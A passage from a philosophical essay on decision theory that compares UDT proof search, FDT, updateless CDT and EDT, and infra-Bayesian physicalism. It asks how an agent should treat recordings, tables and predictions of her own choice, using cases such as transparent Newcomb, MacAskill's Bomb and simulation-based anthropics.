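Step 3 is valid because in ordinary logic a false premise implies anything. The agent could equally have proved a payoff of a billion for A. The best she can prove for B is 3, so she outputs A. The tape still reads B, so she gets no bonus and ends up with 2. She has also made the axiom false. If the tape and the axiom had both specified A, the same reasoning would have led her to output B.

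Slepnev explains that without the axiom, the agent is safe from such proofs. If she could derive a contradiction from supposing that she takes some act, she could prove that the act leads to any utility at all. She would then take it, the supposition would be true, and arithmetic would be inconsistent. So the acts she doesn't take look like consistent possibilities to her, even though only one output was ever possible. Nesov mentions a further safeguard, a rule that the agent performs any act she proves she won't perform. If her axioms are sound, this rule stops her from proving an act impossible. It doesn't help in U_letter, where step 2 would trigger the rule and she would output A anyway.

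A safer axiom leaves out the letter. If the programmer declares an unknown value called tape and adds only that tape = agent(), the proofs give 12 and 3 again. So the agent has to know where the letter came from but not which letter it is. An agent who has already read her record is in a harder position.

It doesn't help to ask which statements are true rather than provable. If agent() outputs B, then "if agent() = A, the tape reads A" and "if agent() = A, the tape reads B" are both true, because their premise is false. A commenter on Slepnev's post shows how this could mislead an agent who assigns probabilities to such statements instead of proving them. Suppose act 1 pays 1,000 and act 2 pays 5, but the agent is 99% sure that if she takes act 1 she gets 1, and that if she takes act 2 she gets 5. She takes act 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true, the first only because she didn't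 take act 1.

### Copies, cards and rocks

Soares and Fallenstein's version goes through the outcomes from best to worst and returns the first policy it can prove leads to the outcome being considered. They apply it to an agent facing a blackmailer who has a copy of her source code. He can release a computer virus that will cost her $150 million unless she pays him $100 million, and he releases it only if he is confident that she would pay. The search starts with the outcome in which she loses nothing. If her program pays, he releases the virus, so there is no proof that paying leads to this outcome. If it refuses, his copy refuses too and he doesn't release the virus, so the search returns "refuse".

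Suppose he has thrown away the source code and kept only a card with her answer from an earlier run, which was "pay". If the programmer describes only the card, then in the program the virus arrives whatever she does. Paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million, so the search returns "pay". Leaving the earlier run out of the program therefore costs her $100 million.

An agent can also miss a dependence by calculating too much. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev, a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets her own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human expects the agent to predict him, so he writes 9. The agent simulates him, sees that he writes 9, and writes 1. The human's number depended on what he expected the agent to do, but once the agent has calculated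 that number, she treats it as fixed, like the letter in U_letter.

The search has a different problem when someone uses it to ask what the tape itself should have output. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs "Low" in a world that pays 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. Because the program provably never outputs Med, there is a proof that if it did, the outcome would be 3, so the search may recommend Med. They ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent. The same problem arises for a tape of the run on (2,3), which provably never outputs A. It can't arise when the search algorithm is choosing for itself, because if the algorithm could prove that it won't return some policy, it would return that policy, which is a contradiction. So an agent can use the search to ask which output of her own program is best, but not which letter would be best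 for a tape considered on its own.

### Replacing the agent's program

Another commenter asked Slepnev what the proofs add to a simpler method, which replaces every call to agent() with a constant, runs the program, and chooses the constant that gives the best result. Slepnev agreed that they add little, apart from detecting programs like agent2(). The simpler method gives the same values as the proofs on U_live, U_letter and U_history.

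To detect copies in other forms, we could replace every part of the program that is provably equivalent to agent(). Whether this includes a stored answer depends on which inputs we compare. The next table shows which systems the method would replace if the agent's program were the original comparer.

| System next door | Equivalent on (2,3) alone? | Equivalent on all nine offers? | Does its letter depend on the function? |
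|---|---|---|---|
| Another live comparer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compiled table | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recording of the run on (2,3) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chance table | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rubber stamp that prints B | Yes | No | No |

Neither choice of inputs gives the right answers. If we compare only (2,3), we replace everything that outputs B, which could include even the "B" in the line that calculates the agent's own payment. In U_letter, if we change every "B" to "A" along with the call, the test for the larger payment becomes "A" == "A", and the program pays 3 + 10 = 13 for an output that should earn at most 12. If we compare all nine offers, we replace the chance table but not the recording.

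We also have to forbid rewriting the program before we make the replacement. Let the number 1 stand for A and 2 for B, and suppose that agent() returns 2 and the world is worth 3. The world program is then equivalent to this one:

```
3 + x × (agent() − 2)
```

The second term is zero for any x. But if we replace agent() with 1, the result is 3 − x, so choosing x = −997 makes A worth 1,000. This is the same problem as the proof from a false premise. A stricter rule would start from the program as written and replace only the parts equivalent to agent(). That prevents the trick, but it requires a program that already has recognisable parts.

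A physical world has no such parts marked out. Suppose the world is a Game of Life grid in which some patterns of cells work as computers running programs. The grid's rules mention only cells and their neighbours, so they don't identify which cells make up a call to agent(). A defender can fairly reply that FDT has the same problem, since an FDT agent would also have to find her function in the grid before she could draw an arrow to it, but neither method provides a way to find the function.

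A recording makes this harder. The stored letter might be a pattern of cells that stays the same from one step to the next. A description that starts with yesterday's grid includes the run that produced the pattern, but one that starts with today's grid may include only the pattern. We can't always work backwards to the run, because different grids in the Game of Life can lead to the same next grid. A pattern produced by the comparer and one produced by something like a coin toss could therefore be identical today, along with every cell around them.

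### Mechanisms and the time of a change

Causal models can include the agent's rule as well as her act. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, pair each ordinary variable with a second variable for its mechanism, which determines how the first responds to its causes. For a decision D, the mechanism D̃ is the agent's decision rule. In their notation, CDT sets the decision and FDT sets the rule:

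```
CDT:  E( U | do(D = d), Obs = obs )
FDT:  E( U | do(D̃ = d̃) )
```

The graph of Newcomb's problem has an arrow from the rule to the mechanism that makes the prediction, so setting the rule also changes what is in the opaque box.

Setting the rule has a less clear meaning for twins, two agents with the same source code. A computer has to compile, or translate, that code into a working policy. We could suppose that the code compiles differently for one agent only, which doesn't change her twin's policy, or that it compiles differently wherever it occurs, which changes both policies. MacDermott and colleagues call the first a physical notion of causation and the second a logical one, and they take FDT to use the logical one. They also describe an "updateless" version of CDT, which chooses a rule for its physical effects. It takes one box in Newcomb's problem but still defects against a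 twin.

This suggests a distinction between two recordings that FDT treats alike. The agent's rule was already in her machine when somebody recorded her own run on (2,3). If the rule had been physically different from the start, the tape would have been different too. But no physical change to her machine would alter a tape of her twin. Here is what each theory would output with the bonus on offer, if the agent hasn't seen the letter:

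| System next door | CDT | Updateless CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tape of her own earlier run | B | A | A |
| Tape of her twin's run | B | B | A |
| Chance table | B | B | B |

The top line assumes that her rule changes before the recording. If somebody instead changes her rule this morning, yesterday's tape stays the same in the physical graph, and updateless CDT outputs B.

In principle, experiments could establish the physical links. MacDermott and colleagues describe a trial in which an outsider randomly assigns acts to similar agents, without letting any predictor foresee the assignments. For updateless CDT, the outsider would assign rules instead. She could give 50 comparers the rule of taking the larger payment and 50 the rule of taking the smaller, then have an engineer compile a sheet from each. On the line for (2,3), the first 50 sheets would read B and the other 50 would read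 A. If coin tosses determined the entries instead, about half of each group would read A. But if the engineer compiled all 100 sheets under the original rule before the outsider assigned rules, every sheet would read B, and the trial would show no dependence.

Nobody knows how to run such a trial for logical links, since it would mean making the same code compile differently everywhere at once. MacDermott and colleagues call this FDT's epistemic problem, because we can't yet say, even in principle, how an agent would learn what she must know to use the theory. They suggest using an updateless version of EDT instead, which needs only observed associations between rules and outcomes. An agent could look at many pairs of twins and see whether one twin's rule is associated with the letters on the other's tapes. They think this theory differs from FDT only on problems that philosophers doubt are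 well defined.

### Tables that do not adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use mechanism variables to identify which systems are agents. On their definition, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

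```
0.75 × 0.9  +  0.25 × 0.1  =  0.70
```

If somebody moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, and the mouse learns of this, the mouse will go left and keep its 70% chance of getting the cheese. A replay of the mouse's old choice would still go right and have a 30% chance.

A thermostat is like the replay. If someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They make a similar argument about reinforcement learning, where they consider the training process an agent but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy no longer changes after training.

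We can test the nine-line sheet by swapping the effects of its letters, so that "A" brings payment B and "B" brings payment A. On (2,3), the clerk still reads B but gets 2 instead of 3. An engineer who knew about the swap before compiling the sheet would have written different letters, so the sheet and engineer together may count as an agent, but the finished sheet alone does not. The tape gives the same result.

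So does the live comparer, because its rule doesn't represent what the letters cause. After the swap, it too outputs B and gets 2 until somebody rewrites its rule. Slepnev's agent() does adapt, because it reads the world program each time it chooses. The definition therefore doesn't track whether a system computes the decision function or whether its output depends on that function. The comparer computes the function without adapting, and the tape's letter depends on the function even though the tape neither adapts nor computes.

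Kenton and colleagues provide a precise way to say when a change occurs. They distinguish changes made before a policy is selected, to which the agent can respond, from changes made afterwards, to which it can't. For a recording or a compiled table, the dividing line is when somebody stores the answer. The letter on a tape recorded yesterday can depend on anything that affected yesterday's run, but not on a change made this morning.

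### Computations that the universe runs

None of these methods specifies which physical processes count as running a program. Kosoy and Appel try to make that part of the theory in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. Their agent has joint beliefs about what every program outputs and about the physical state of the universe. An operation called the bridge transform extends those beliefs to cover which computations are physically manifest, or roughly, which programs the universe executes. The agent can then locate herself by asking on which inputs the universe runs her source code, so she doesn't need a separate rule for where in the universe she is.

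This only works if the agent is uncertain about what programs output. In a reply to a reader of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy says that if you ask whether the universe is running 2 + 2, the answer is always yes. Ordinary probabilities are not enough, because with them the bridge transform breaks down and more or less every program counts as running. The theory therefore uses Knightian uncertainty, in which the agent doesn't settle on a single probability for each possibility. It represents a belief as a set of probability-like measures and judges an option by the worst of them. The stored constant caused a related problem for proof search, where an agent who already knew her output could no longer ask what would follow from a different one.

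The informal statement of the theory leaves open whether a finished sheet counts as running the comparer. The word "executes" suggests a process with steps, which would rule out nine letters on paper. But the bridge transform starts from beliefs about outputs and physical states, and those beliefs could include a link between the program and the ink. On one hypothesis, the letter for (2,3) is whatever the comparer's program returns, and the agent is uncertain what that is. The ink then varies with the program's output, so the sheet seems to make a fact about the program physically manifest. If the hypothesis is instead that somebody chose the letters by tossing coins, the ink doesn't vary with the output.

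If that reading is right, the theory separates the compiled table from the chance table, but "manifest" means something closer to dependence than to computing. This is an inference from the theory's general form, and a formal treatment of records could overturn it. A later post, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), describes the view behind the theory: existence is a matter of whether a computation is "instantiated anywhere in the universe in any way". That description seems broad enough to include a replay, but it leaves open whether a replay instantiates the computation.

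The uncertainty may matter less when the agent considers the whole history of the universe. If her hypothesis covers yesterday as well as today, it includes the live run, so the universe has executed the program on (2,3) whether or not the tape does so again. Kosoy illustrates the theory's values with a simplified agent who cares only about being in a red room and being in a green room. The universe may run the program for both experiences, only the red one, only the green one, or neither, and the theory requires "both" to be the best and "neither" the worst. These possibilities differ in which programs run, not in how often they run, so in this simplified picture replaying a run that has already happened would make things neither better nor worse.

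### What each method needs to know about the past

The methods require different kinds of information about how somebody made the tape or table.

| Method | What the user must supply | What happens to a stored letter without it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof search | A world program that includes the run behind the letter, or an equation linking an unknown letter to agent() | The letter is a constant, and the agent finds no dependence |
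| Replacing calls to agent() | A world program that includes the run behind the letter | The letter stays the same when the calls change |
| Replacing everything equivalent to agent() | A way to tell the agent's stored answers from matching letters with another source | The method also replaces chance tables, or rubber stamps |
| Physical mechanism graph | When the agent acquired her rule, and when somebody stored the answer | A change made after the recording leaves the letter alone |
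| Logical-causal graph | An arrow from the agent's rule to the run behind the letter | The letter has no link to the rule |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | A hypothesis about how the letter varies with the program's output | The theory has no basis for connecting the ink with the program |

Often the agent won't know for certain the history of the sheet next door, which is a problem for proof search. Soares and Fallenstein point out that it needs a proof of a definite outcome, which may not exist when chance is involved. If the sheet might be compiled or might come from coin tosses, the agent can't prove what either output will earn her. The programmer can avoid this by making the world program return an expected value. With an even chance of each history, A is worth 9.5 and B is worth 5.5, so the agent outputs A. But the programmer can't get the even chance from proofs. She has to estimate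 it from evidence about the sheet, as she would if she were drawing the graph by hand.

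## When the agent already knows what the recording says

So far, the agent has never seen the letter on the tape before choosing. Suppose she now plays the tape first and finds that it ends in B. A proof search can no longer connect the letter to the agent once a programmer types the letter in as a constant, and an agent who has played the tape seems to be in a similar position. If she still supposes that the tape would have ended in A had she chosen A, she is supposing something she can see is false.

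### A prediction in plain view

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that consequence. They discuss a version of Newcomb's problem, which they credit to Gary Drescher, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor, who is still right 99% of the time, puts $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if she predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing both boxes full. The contents of the second box therefore record her prediction, and the agent sees them before choosing.

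An agent who sees the million gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one. Followers of CDT and EDT both take two. An agent who follows FDT takes one. She sets only her output for seeing a full box, so let q be the fixed probability that she would take both boxes if the second were empty. Her two options are then worth:

```
one box:    0.99 × $1,000,000  +  0.01 × q × $1,000  =  $990,000 + $10q
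two boxes:  0.01 × $1,001,000  +  0.99 × q × $1,000  =  $10,010 + $990q
```

If the box were empty, she would do best to take both, so q should be 1. The values are then $990,010 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. She calculates this while looking at a full box, but when she supposes that she takes both boxes, she also supposes that she would probably have seen an empty one.

She doesn't believe that the box is empty or might empty itself. Her belief and her supposition differ in the original problem too, where the box is opaque. There, an FDT agent expects to take one box, so she is already 99% sure that the million is inside, and she still leaves the $1,000 behind. Looking into the box raises her confidence to 100%, but her calculation never used that confidence.

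An agent who follows the theory may have to accept a loss that she can foresee. Yudkowsky and Soares have a smaller version of the computer-virus blackmail, in which the blackmailer demands $1,000, his program would cost the agent $1,000,000, and he sometimes predicts wrongly. When he starts the program, it sends her a letter, which is in effect a record that she pays. Suppose he wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time. An agent who refuses then loses $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 an agent who pays would lose. So she refuses even after she receives the letter, although she knows that he has made his rare mistake and that refusing will now cost her $1,000,000. If his error rate were above 0.1%, she would pay.

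Followers of EDT take one box when they can't see the prediction and two when they can, so a predictor who knows this leaves the box empty for those who will look. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent would therefore pay for a blindfold. If the predictor foresees the blindfold, wearing it raises her expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so she can gain a lot by leaving a recording sealed.

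### Which choice the tape records

The transparent box differs from the tape of the comparer in one respect, which is that the agent's actual input matches the input used to predict her choice. The predictor worked out what she would do on seeing a full box, and she sees a full box. Yesterday's tape came from a run on (2,3) in which the agent had not read any tape. Today she faces (2,3) and has also read "B", so her input is different.

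Under FDT's formula, she therefore sets her output for "(2,3), having read B", while the tape records her output for "(2,3), having read nothing". If the two outputs are not linked, the letter stays at B whatever she does and the bystander's bonus of 10 is unavailable, so A is worth 2 and B is worth 3. She could still output A, contrary to the tape, without inconsistency, since a function may give B on one input and A on another.

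An agent who chooses a whole policy can even profit from contradicting her tape. Suppose she knew about the tape and the bonus yesterday, and that only today's payments count. If her policy is to choose A when she has read nothing, the tape ends in A and she gets the bonus today. Her best response after reading "A" is B, which pays 3 + 10 = 13, compared with 12 for repeating A.

However, the letter on the tape may be like the repainted wall, a difference that her procedure doesn't use. If she doesn't use what she has read in her reasoning, a tape made before she read the letter also records what she does afterwards, and the letter on it varies with today's output. This is awkwardly circular, because whether she should use the letter is part of what she is trying to decide.

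### Tapes that describe their own effect

Now suppose the tape is meant to record the choice the agent makes after reading it. An ordinary recorder couldn't make such a tape, because it would have to record the choice before she made it. A predictor could try to write one by working out how she would respond to each letter.

Let the agent have two actions, A and B, and let f(r) be what she does after reading the letter r. The tape is accurate only if

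```
r = f(r)
```

A letter that satisfies this equation is a fixed point of f. There are only four possible rules:

| Rule | After reading A | After reading B | Accurate letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | A | A |
| Always B | B | B | B |
| Do what the tape predicts | A | B | A or B |
| Do the opposite | B | A | None |

If the agent always does the opposite of what it reads, the predictor can't write an accurate tape, even if she knows both f(A) and f(B). If the agent reads the tape and then decides by tossing a fair coin, either letter will be right half the time.

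An agent who does whatever the tape predicts causes a different problem, since either letter would be accurate. Suppose the predictor tries A first and moves on to B only if A fails. She writes A, but a predictor who started with B would have written B. The letter still depends on the agent's function, because if the function had given B on reading A, the predictor would have rejected A and written B. But it also depends on which letter she tried first.

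A commenter on *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* points out that perfect predictors who reveal something about their prediction are often impossible, because the agent can do the opposite. The transparent boxes avoid this problem because the predictor only has to work out what the agent would do on seeing a full box, even if the agent never sees one. An agent who always defies the prediction would take both boxes if the second were full, so the predictor leaves it empty. The agent then takes only the empty box and gets nothing, but the predictor was still right about what the agent would have done if the box had been full.

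### The note and the bomb

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, makes the best-known objection to how FDT treats a record that the agent has read. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to find out which box she would take, then put a bomb in Left if the prediction was Right and kept Left empty otherwise. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion times, and left a note saying she had predicted Right and so planted the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor, so she has no reputation to protect.

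The note is a derived record, like the scribe's. CDT and EDT both recommend Right. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends Left, because if the agent's procedure gave Left, the simulation would have given Left too and there would be no bomb.

Let L be the cost to her of burning to death, in dollars. On MacAskill's reading of FDT, her expected losses are

```
Left:   L / 10^24
Right:  $100 (almost exactly)
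```

Left has the lower expected cost unless L is more than $10^26. If she values her life at $1,000,000, the figure Yudkowsky and Soares use in other examples, the expected cost of Left is $10^-18.

This calculation assumes that the simulated agent faced the same input as the real one. Another commenter on MacAskill's post pointed out that the post doesn't specify what the simulation saw. Suppose it saw an empty Left box. Any sensible agent takes an empty box that costs nothing, so the prediction should have been Left, and a real agent who sees a bomb can conclude that the predictor made a rare mistake. The note then misreports the function's output for "Left is empty". Changing the output for "bomb in Left" wouldn't change the note, so FDT recommends Right, as everybody else does.

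If the simulation saw a bomb and the same note, the note does record the function's output on the agent's own input. FDT then recommends Left, and MacAskill's objection applies. (The agent may also wonder whether she is the simulation, in which case no bomb will go off.)

The outcome for a follower of CDT depends just as much on what the simulated agent saw. She takes Left when it is empty and Right when Left holds a bomb, so she does whatever the note predicts, and either note would be accurate. If the simulated agent saw an empty box, she almost always finds Left empty and pays nothing. If it saw a bomb, she almost always finds a bomb and pays $100. So FDT has its $100 advantage over CDT only in the version where it also recommends taking the bomb.

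The stated error rate can't hold for every agent. If the predictor's note is meant to match what an agent does after reading it, and she always does the opposite of what is written, the note will be wrong every time. The problem has to exclude such agents, or the predictor has to be predicting something else.

### Whether the note is now a fixed fact

MacAskill argues that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. The principle is that when an agent knows for certain what state the world is in and what each option would give her, she should take the option that gives her the most. The agent can see the bomb and has read the note, so she has no probabilities to weigh. She will burn if she takes Left and lose $100 if she takes Right. MacAskill answers the objection that nobody should be completely certain of anything by saying that a similar principle could cover near-certainty.

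Heighn has defended FDT against this case in several posts, including *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) and *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025). Heighn argues from subjunctive dependence that the agent can't treat the prediction as fixed, because the predictor modelled her decision procedure. Agents who take Left save $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases. Heighn compares the case to one in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he predicts that she will pay him once they reach town. She is already in town when payment is due, but he would have left her in the desert if she were someone who wouldn't pay.

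Both sides can accept the count of cases. If the simulation sees a bomb, an agent choosing before the prediction would want to be someone who takes Left. But MacAskill allows that the best disposition and the best act may differ, and he would assess each separately. So the count doesn't show that the agent should still rely on it after she has seen the bomb.

In comments MacAskill quotes, Abram Demski says FDT should do well by the probabilities that define the problem, before the agent has seen anything. MacAskill objects that this standard gives absurd advice. Suppose a diner expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. Judged by her old expectation, she should order avocado. The reply in the comments is that the old probabilities are for judging whole policies. Even by her original expectations, "order whichever I turn out to like" beats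 "order avocado whatever happens", so she orders hummus. What she would order doesn't affect which sandwich she turns out to like, but in Bomb, what the agent does on seeing a bomb affects how likely it is to see one, so the same standard still recommends Left.

That reply deals with the sandwiches, but it only restates the disagreement about the bomb. A defender compares the agent who sees the bomb to a gambler who made an excellent bet and lost. But the gambler can't take her bet back, while the agent can still choose Right. A defender who calls the agent's choice part of the original bet is assuming that the note varies with what she does now.

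Another comment on the post is that she has more reason to doubt the story than to believe she has met such a rare error. If she starts with a suspicion s that the predictor plants a bomb for everyone, Left has an expected cost of about s × L. With L at $1,000,000, FDT recommends Right as soon as s is greater than 1 in 10,000. In any realistic version of the case, an ordinary doubt of that size would outweigh the stated error rate of one in a trillion trillion.

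### Without impossible suppositions

After reading the tape, the agent finds it harder to ignore that FDT's suppositions are logically impossible. A machine that had read its own source code and worked out that the code outputs B would find this just as hard to ignore. Two other accounts try to avoid such suppositions.

On one view, there are only the choices an agent makes and the things she observes, and no fact about what would have happened if she had chosen differently. Before she chooses, she doesn't know her output, so she can ask what follows if it is A and what follows if it is B. These conditionals are useful only while she is uncertain, because a premise she knows to be false implies anything. Somebody who already knows the output therefore can't use them to judge whether she chose well.

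On the other account, her source code depends on her whole policy, including what she would do after reading the code. If she would output A after reading a program that outputs B, that program is not hers, and she would have read different code. Supposing that she outputs A involves no contradiction, but it changes the past, since her programmers must have written another program.

A critic objects that worlds with different programmers may differ in irrelevant ways. Suppose a machine has learned that going left gives a reward of 10 and going right gives 5. To consider going right, it has to imagine that its programmers wrote something else, and the most likely world where they did may be one where going right gives 100. The machine might then go right because of a reward that exists only in the imagined world. The account's defender replies that it is even stranger to imagine that a program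 that always picks the best option picks the worse one. That may be so, but we still need a rule for how much of the past to change, because a different programmer might never have made a tape.

### What the agent has been told

Chris Leong argues that these suppositions reflect the agent's state of knowledge rather than the physical world. In *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game*, two players each choose A or B. Each gets 10 if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. Player 1 will in fact choose A. Somebody tells player 2 either that she will inevitably make the same choice as player 1, or that player 1 will choose A.

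If player 2 hears that the choices will match, she compares both players choosing A with both choosing B, so player 1's choice varies with hers. If she hears that player 1 will choose A, she holds that choice fixed. She chooses A either way, which makes both statements true. The two cases differ physically only in what somebody told her, yet she treats player 1's choice as linked to hers in the first and as settled in the second.

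This corresponds to the difference between a sealed tape and one she has read, but the correspondence depends on the payoffs. Suppose the tape replaces player 1 and the bystander's bonus applies. If she learns only that the tape's letter will match her own, A is worth 12 and B is worth 3, so she outputs A and the tape must end in A. If she learns that the tape ends in B, she outputs B. If she learns that it ends in A, she still outputs B, because B is worth 13 and A is worth 12, and the letters don't match. The two kinds of information no longer lead to the same choice, and they can't both describe the same tape.

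An agent who follows FDT lets the recorded letter vary with her choice only if she knows that the two match because of how the letter got onto the tape. If a truthful bystander tells her that the letter on a slip, chosen by coin toss, happens to match her choice, she still treats that letter as fixed.

Leong later revised his view. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019), he considers the transparent boxes with a perfect predictor. An agent who sees the million is certain to take one box, so only one choice is consistent with what she knows, and the question of what she should do is trivial. To make it nontrivial, Leong erases her knowledge that the box is full. There are then two consistent possibilities. Either she sees a full box, takes it alone and gets $1,000,000, or she sees an empty one, takes both and gets $1,000, so taking one box is better.

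The erasure also changes whose winnings count. Leong counts the winnings of the agent at the end of the problem, whatever she saw, instead of those of the agent who sees a million. Someone who agrees with MacAskill would reject this change in Bomb, because the agent who sees the bomb is the one who will burn. Leong's method makes the supposition consistent, but it doesn't explain why the agent should set aside something she knows.

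For a tape, the verdict depends on whether the agent has read it and on which choice it records. In the table, the sealed tape comes from an earlier run on the same input she has now. "Varies" means she supposes a different letter when she supposes a different choice.

| Account | Sealed tape | Tape she has read, from a run before she read it | Tape she has read, predicting her choice after reading it |
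|---|---|---|---|
| FDT's formula | Varies | Fixed, unless her procedure ignores the letter | Varies: she supposes that she would have read something else |
| No fact about other choices | Varies while she doesn't know her output | Fixed | If she is sure the tape is accurate, she knows her choice and has nothing left to compare |
| Source code depends on policy | Varies, because other code would have made the tape | Fixed if the other code differs only in how it responds to the letter | Varies: other code would have led to another prediction |
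| Leong's erasure | Varies if she knows that the letters must match | Fixed, because both choices are already consistent with the letter | Varies once she erases the letter |

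## Whether the agent could be the recording

An agent who has played the tape knows its letter, but she may still wonder where her own thinking is happening. If yesterday's run and today's start from the same beliefs and observations, she can't tell from what she sees which day it is. And if a replay could contain thinking like hers, she can't rule out that she is in one. Philosophers use the word "anthropics" for reasoning about which of several observers one is.

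### Suspecting a simulation

*Would solving logical counterfactuals solve anthropics*, an online discussion from 2019, asks whether a good account of FDT's impossible suppositions would settle such questions too. The first answer describes a problem similar to the transparent boxes. A predictor offers an agent a very large pile of money only if she would take most of it but not all. An agent who chooses her policy in advance can pick taking most of it, but one who is already looking at the pile has to explain why taking all of it wouldn't get her all of it. According to the answer, she has to take seriously the possibility that she is in a simulation, where taking all of it would prevent the real agent from being offered the pile.

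A critic in the discussion accepts this only as an analogy and prefers to keep claims about conscious simulations out of decision theory. A predictor might work out a person's choice from general facts about her, without a simulation detailed enough to be conscious. It could also use one simulation to predict a million identical players, so each player's chance of being the simulation would be tiny.

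The tiny chance turns out to be enough. Suppose N agents with the same decision function play Newcomb's problem, a perfect predictor runs one simulation to fill all their boxes, and each agent wants the group's total winnings to be as large as possible. An agent who reasons causally, but thinks she is equally likely to be any of the N + 1, compares what she gains and loses by taking one box:

```
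if she is the simulation:   1/(N + 1)  ×  N × $1,000,000   gained
if she is a player:         N/(N + 1)  ×  $1,000           lost
```

The gain is 1,000 times the loss whatever N is, because as N grows, the money that depends on the simulation grows at the same rate as her chance of being the simulation shrinks.

Similar reasoning applies to the predictor with a tape. Because a drug erased the agent's memory of the recording, she can wonder whether it is still yesterday and the machine is recording her now. If it is, taking one box will probably fill tomorrow's box. The calculation is the same as when the assistant might play today's tape, so even a follower of CDT should take one box if the chance that it is still yesterday is above 1 in 980. The earlier conclusion that she takes both boxes assumed she was sure the recording was over. Her reason for taking one box is that she might be in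 the recorded run, so she doesn't need to believe that she might be in the replay.

### Two ways to decide what counts as an instance

A defender of the connection between the two subjects would say that the agent should think she might be any system whose output depends on her decision function. The strongest version of this proposal covers every method that predicts her equally well, whether by simulating her physics or by reasoning abstractly about what she would do, and counts them all as equally conscious.

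The critic would instead give FDT a list of instances drawn from a separate theory of mind. Anyone who changed her mind about consciousness could replace the list without changing the rest of FDT. FDT would still recompute everything that depends on the function, including tapes, but only systems on the list could be the agent.

The defender argues mainly from simplicity. Decision theory already needs an account of dependence, so using it again adds nothing, while a free-standing theory of consciousness adds a property that a lump of matter might arbitrarily have or lack. The defender also argues that if thinking about instances and thinking about dependence played the same part in an agent's reasoning, we would have no reason to keep both notions. The critic replies that using dependence as the test also means choosing a theory of mind, and a very permissive one. If that theory is right,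 the list will contain exactly the systems that pass the dependence test, and the two designs will agree. So simplicity is no reason to prefer the defender's design unless we already have grounds for the permissive theory.

The defender compares the dispute to a disagreement between two programmers writing a library for decision theory. One wants the library to call a separate module for consciousness, so that others can replace the module later. The other can't see where the call would go, and suspects that the library would do the same work twice.

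FDT's formula can work out how a recording's output affects a bank balance without using the list. The agent needs the list only if she has beliefs or goals about herself, such as a wish not to be in pain. This favours the critic's design, because someone can then calculate with recordings while remaining undecided about minds.

Another difficulty with using dependence to settle identity is that dependence often runs only one way. If the agent could be a certain system, that system should also possibly be her. But the tape's letter would have been different if her function had given another output, while editing the tape would not change her function. Leong describes a similarly one-sided variant of the cooperation game, in which one player hears that the other will choose A, and the other hears that the two choices will match. Only the second player treats the other's choice as varying with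 her own. If this kind of link made one player an instance of the other, only one of the two would be an instance.

### Having the agent in its past

The defender also makes a weaker claim, which we can call the ancestry claim: anything linked to the agent has her somewhere in its computation, if its past counts as part of that computation. For example, a transcript of a conversation has a thinker in its past, because somebody had to work out what to say, but nobody infers from this that the paper is conscious.

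The critic complained that "having the agent in its computation" could mean either that she is in the system's past or that the system itself contains a mind like hers. The first is easy to accept for a transcript, but it doesn't support the second. The defender suggested that the two might coincide once we understood dependence properly, but then answered the critic's examples using only the claim that she is in the system's past.

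The ancestry claim gives sensible results for the recording and the two tables. If we trace each to its source, as in *GAZP vs. GLUT*, the recording and the compiled table lead back to a live run, and the chance table leads back only to coin flips.

An alien comparer shares no causal history with the agent, but it carries out the same procedure, so the claim covers it too. A predictor who proves what the agent will choose is less clearly covered. Suppose she writes "B" on a card after reasoning that the comparer takes the larger payment and that 3 is larger than 2. Her proof compares the payments, so in a broad sense she has carried out the agent's procedure. For a complicated agent, though, a predictor might find a proof that barely resembles the agent's reasoning. The claim then holds only if "having the agent in its computation" includes any reliable way of working out the agent's output,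 and that broader reading makes the claim less informative about the card's past.

### Boxes and an asteroid

The critic looks for something that is linked to the agent but whose history doesn't include her. The first example is a box that always outputs "true". Someone she has good reason to trust tells her that the box's output will match hers, so from her point of view, its output now varies with her choice. *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* makes the same point about two players, where the link depends on what one player has learned. But the box has never had anything to do with her. A second person in an entirely different situation could learn that the same box matches him. If a link were enough for shared experience, the box would then be having both people's experiences at once.

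The defender asks how anyone could reliably put an agent in that position. Perhaps a predictor simulated her, found that she would output "true", and picked the "true" box from a shelf that also held a "false" one. If she were going to output "false", the predictor would have picked the other box. So the choice of box depends on her, and the simulation used to make it contains a copy of her. The engineer who kept the first coin-tossed sheet to match the comparer made the same kind of selection. If nobody selected the box and the predictor's statement was a lucky guess, the defender says that the agent has a poor picture of the world, even though her belief about the match is true.

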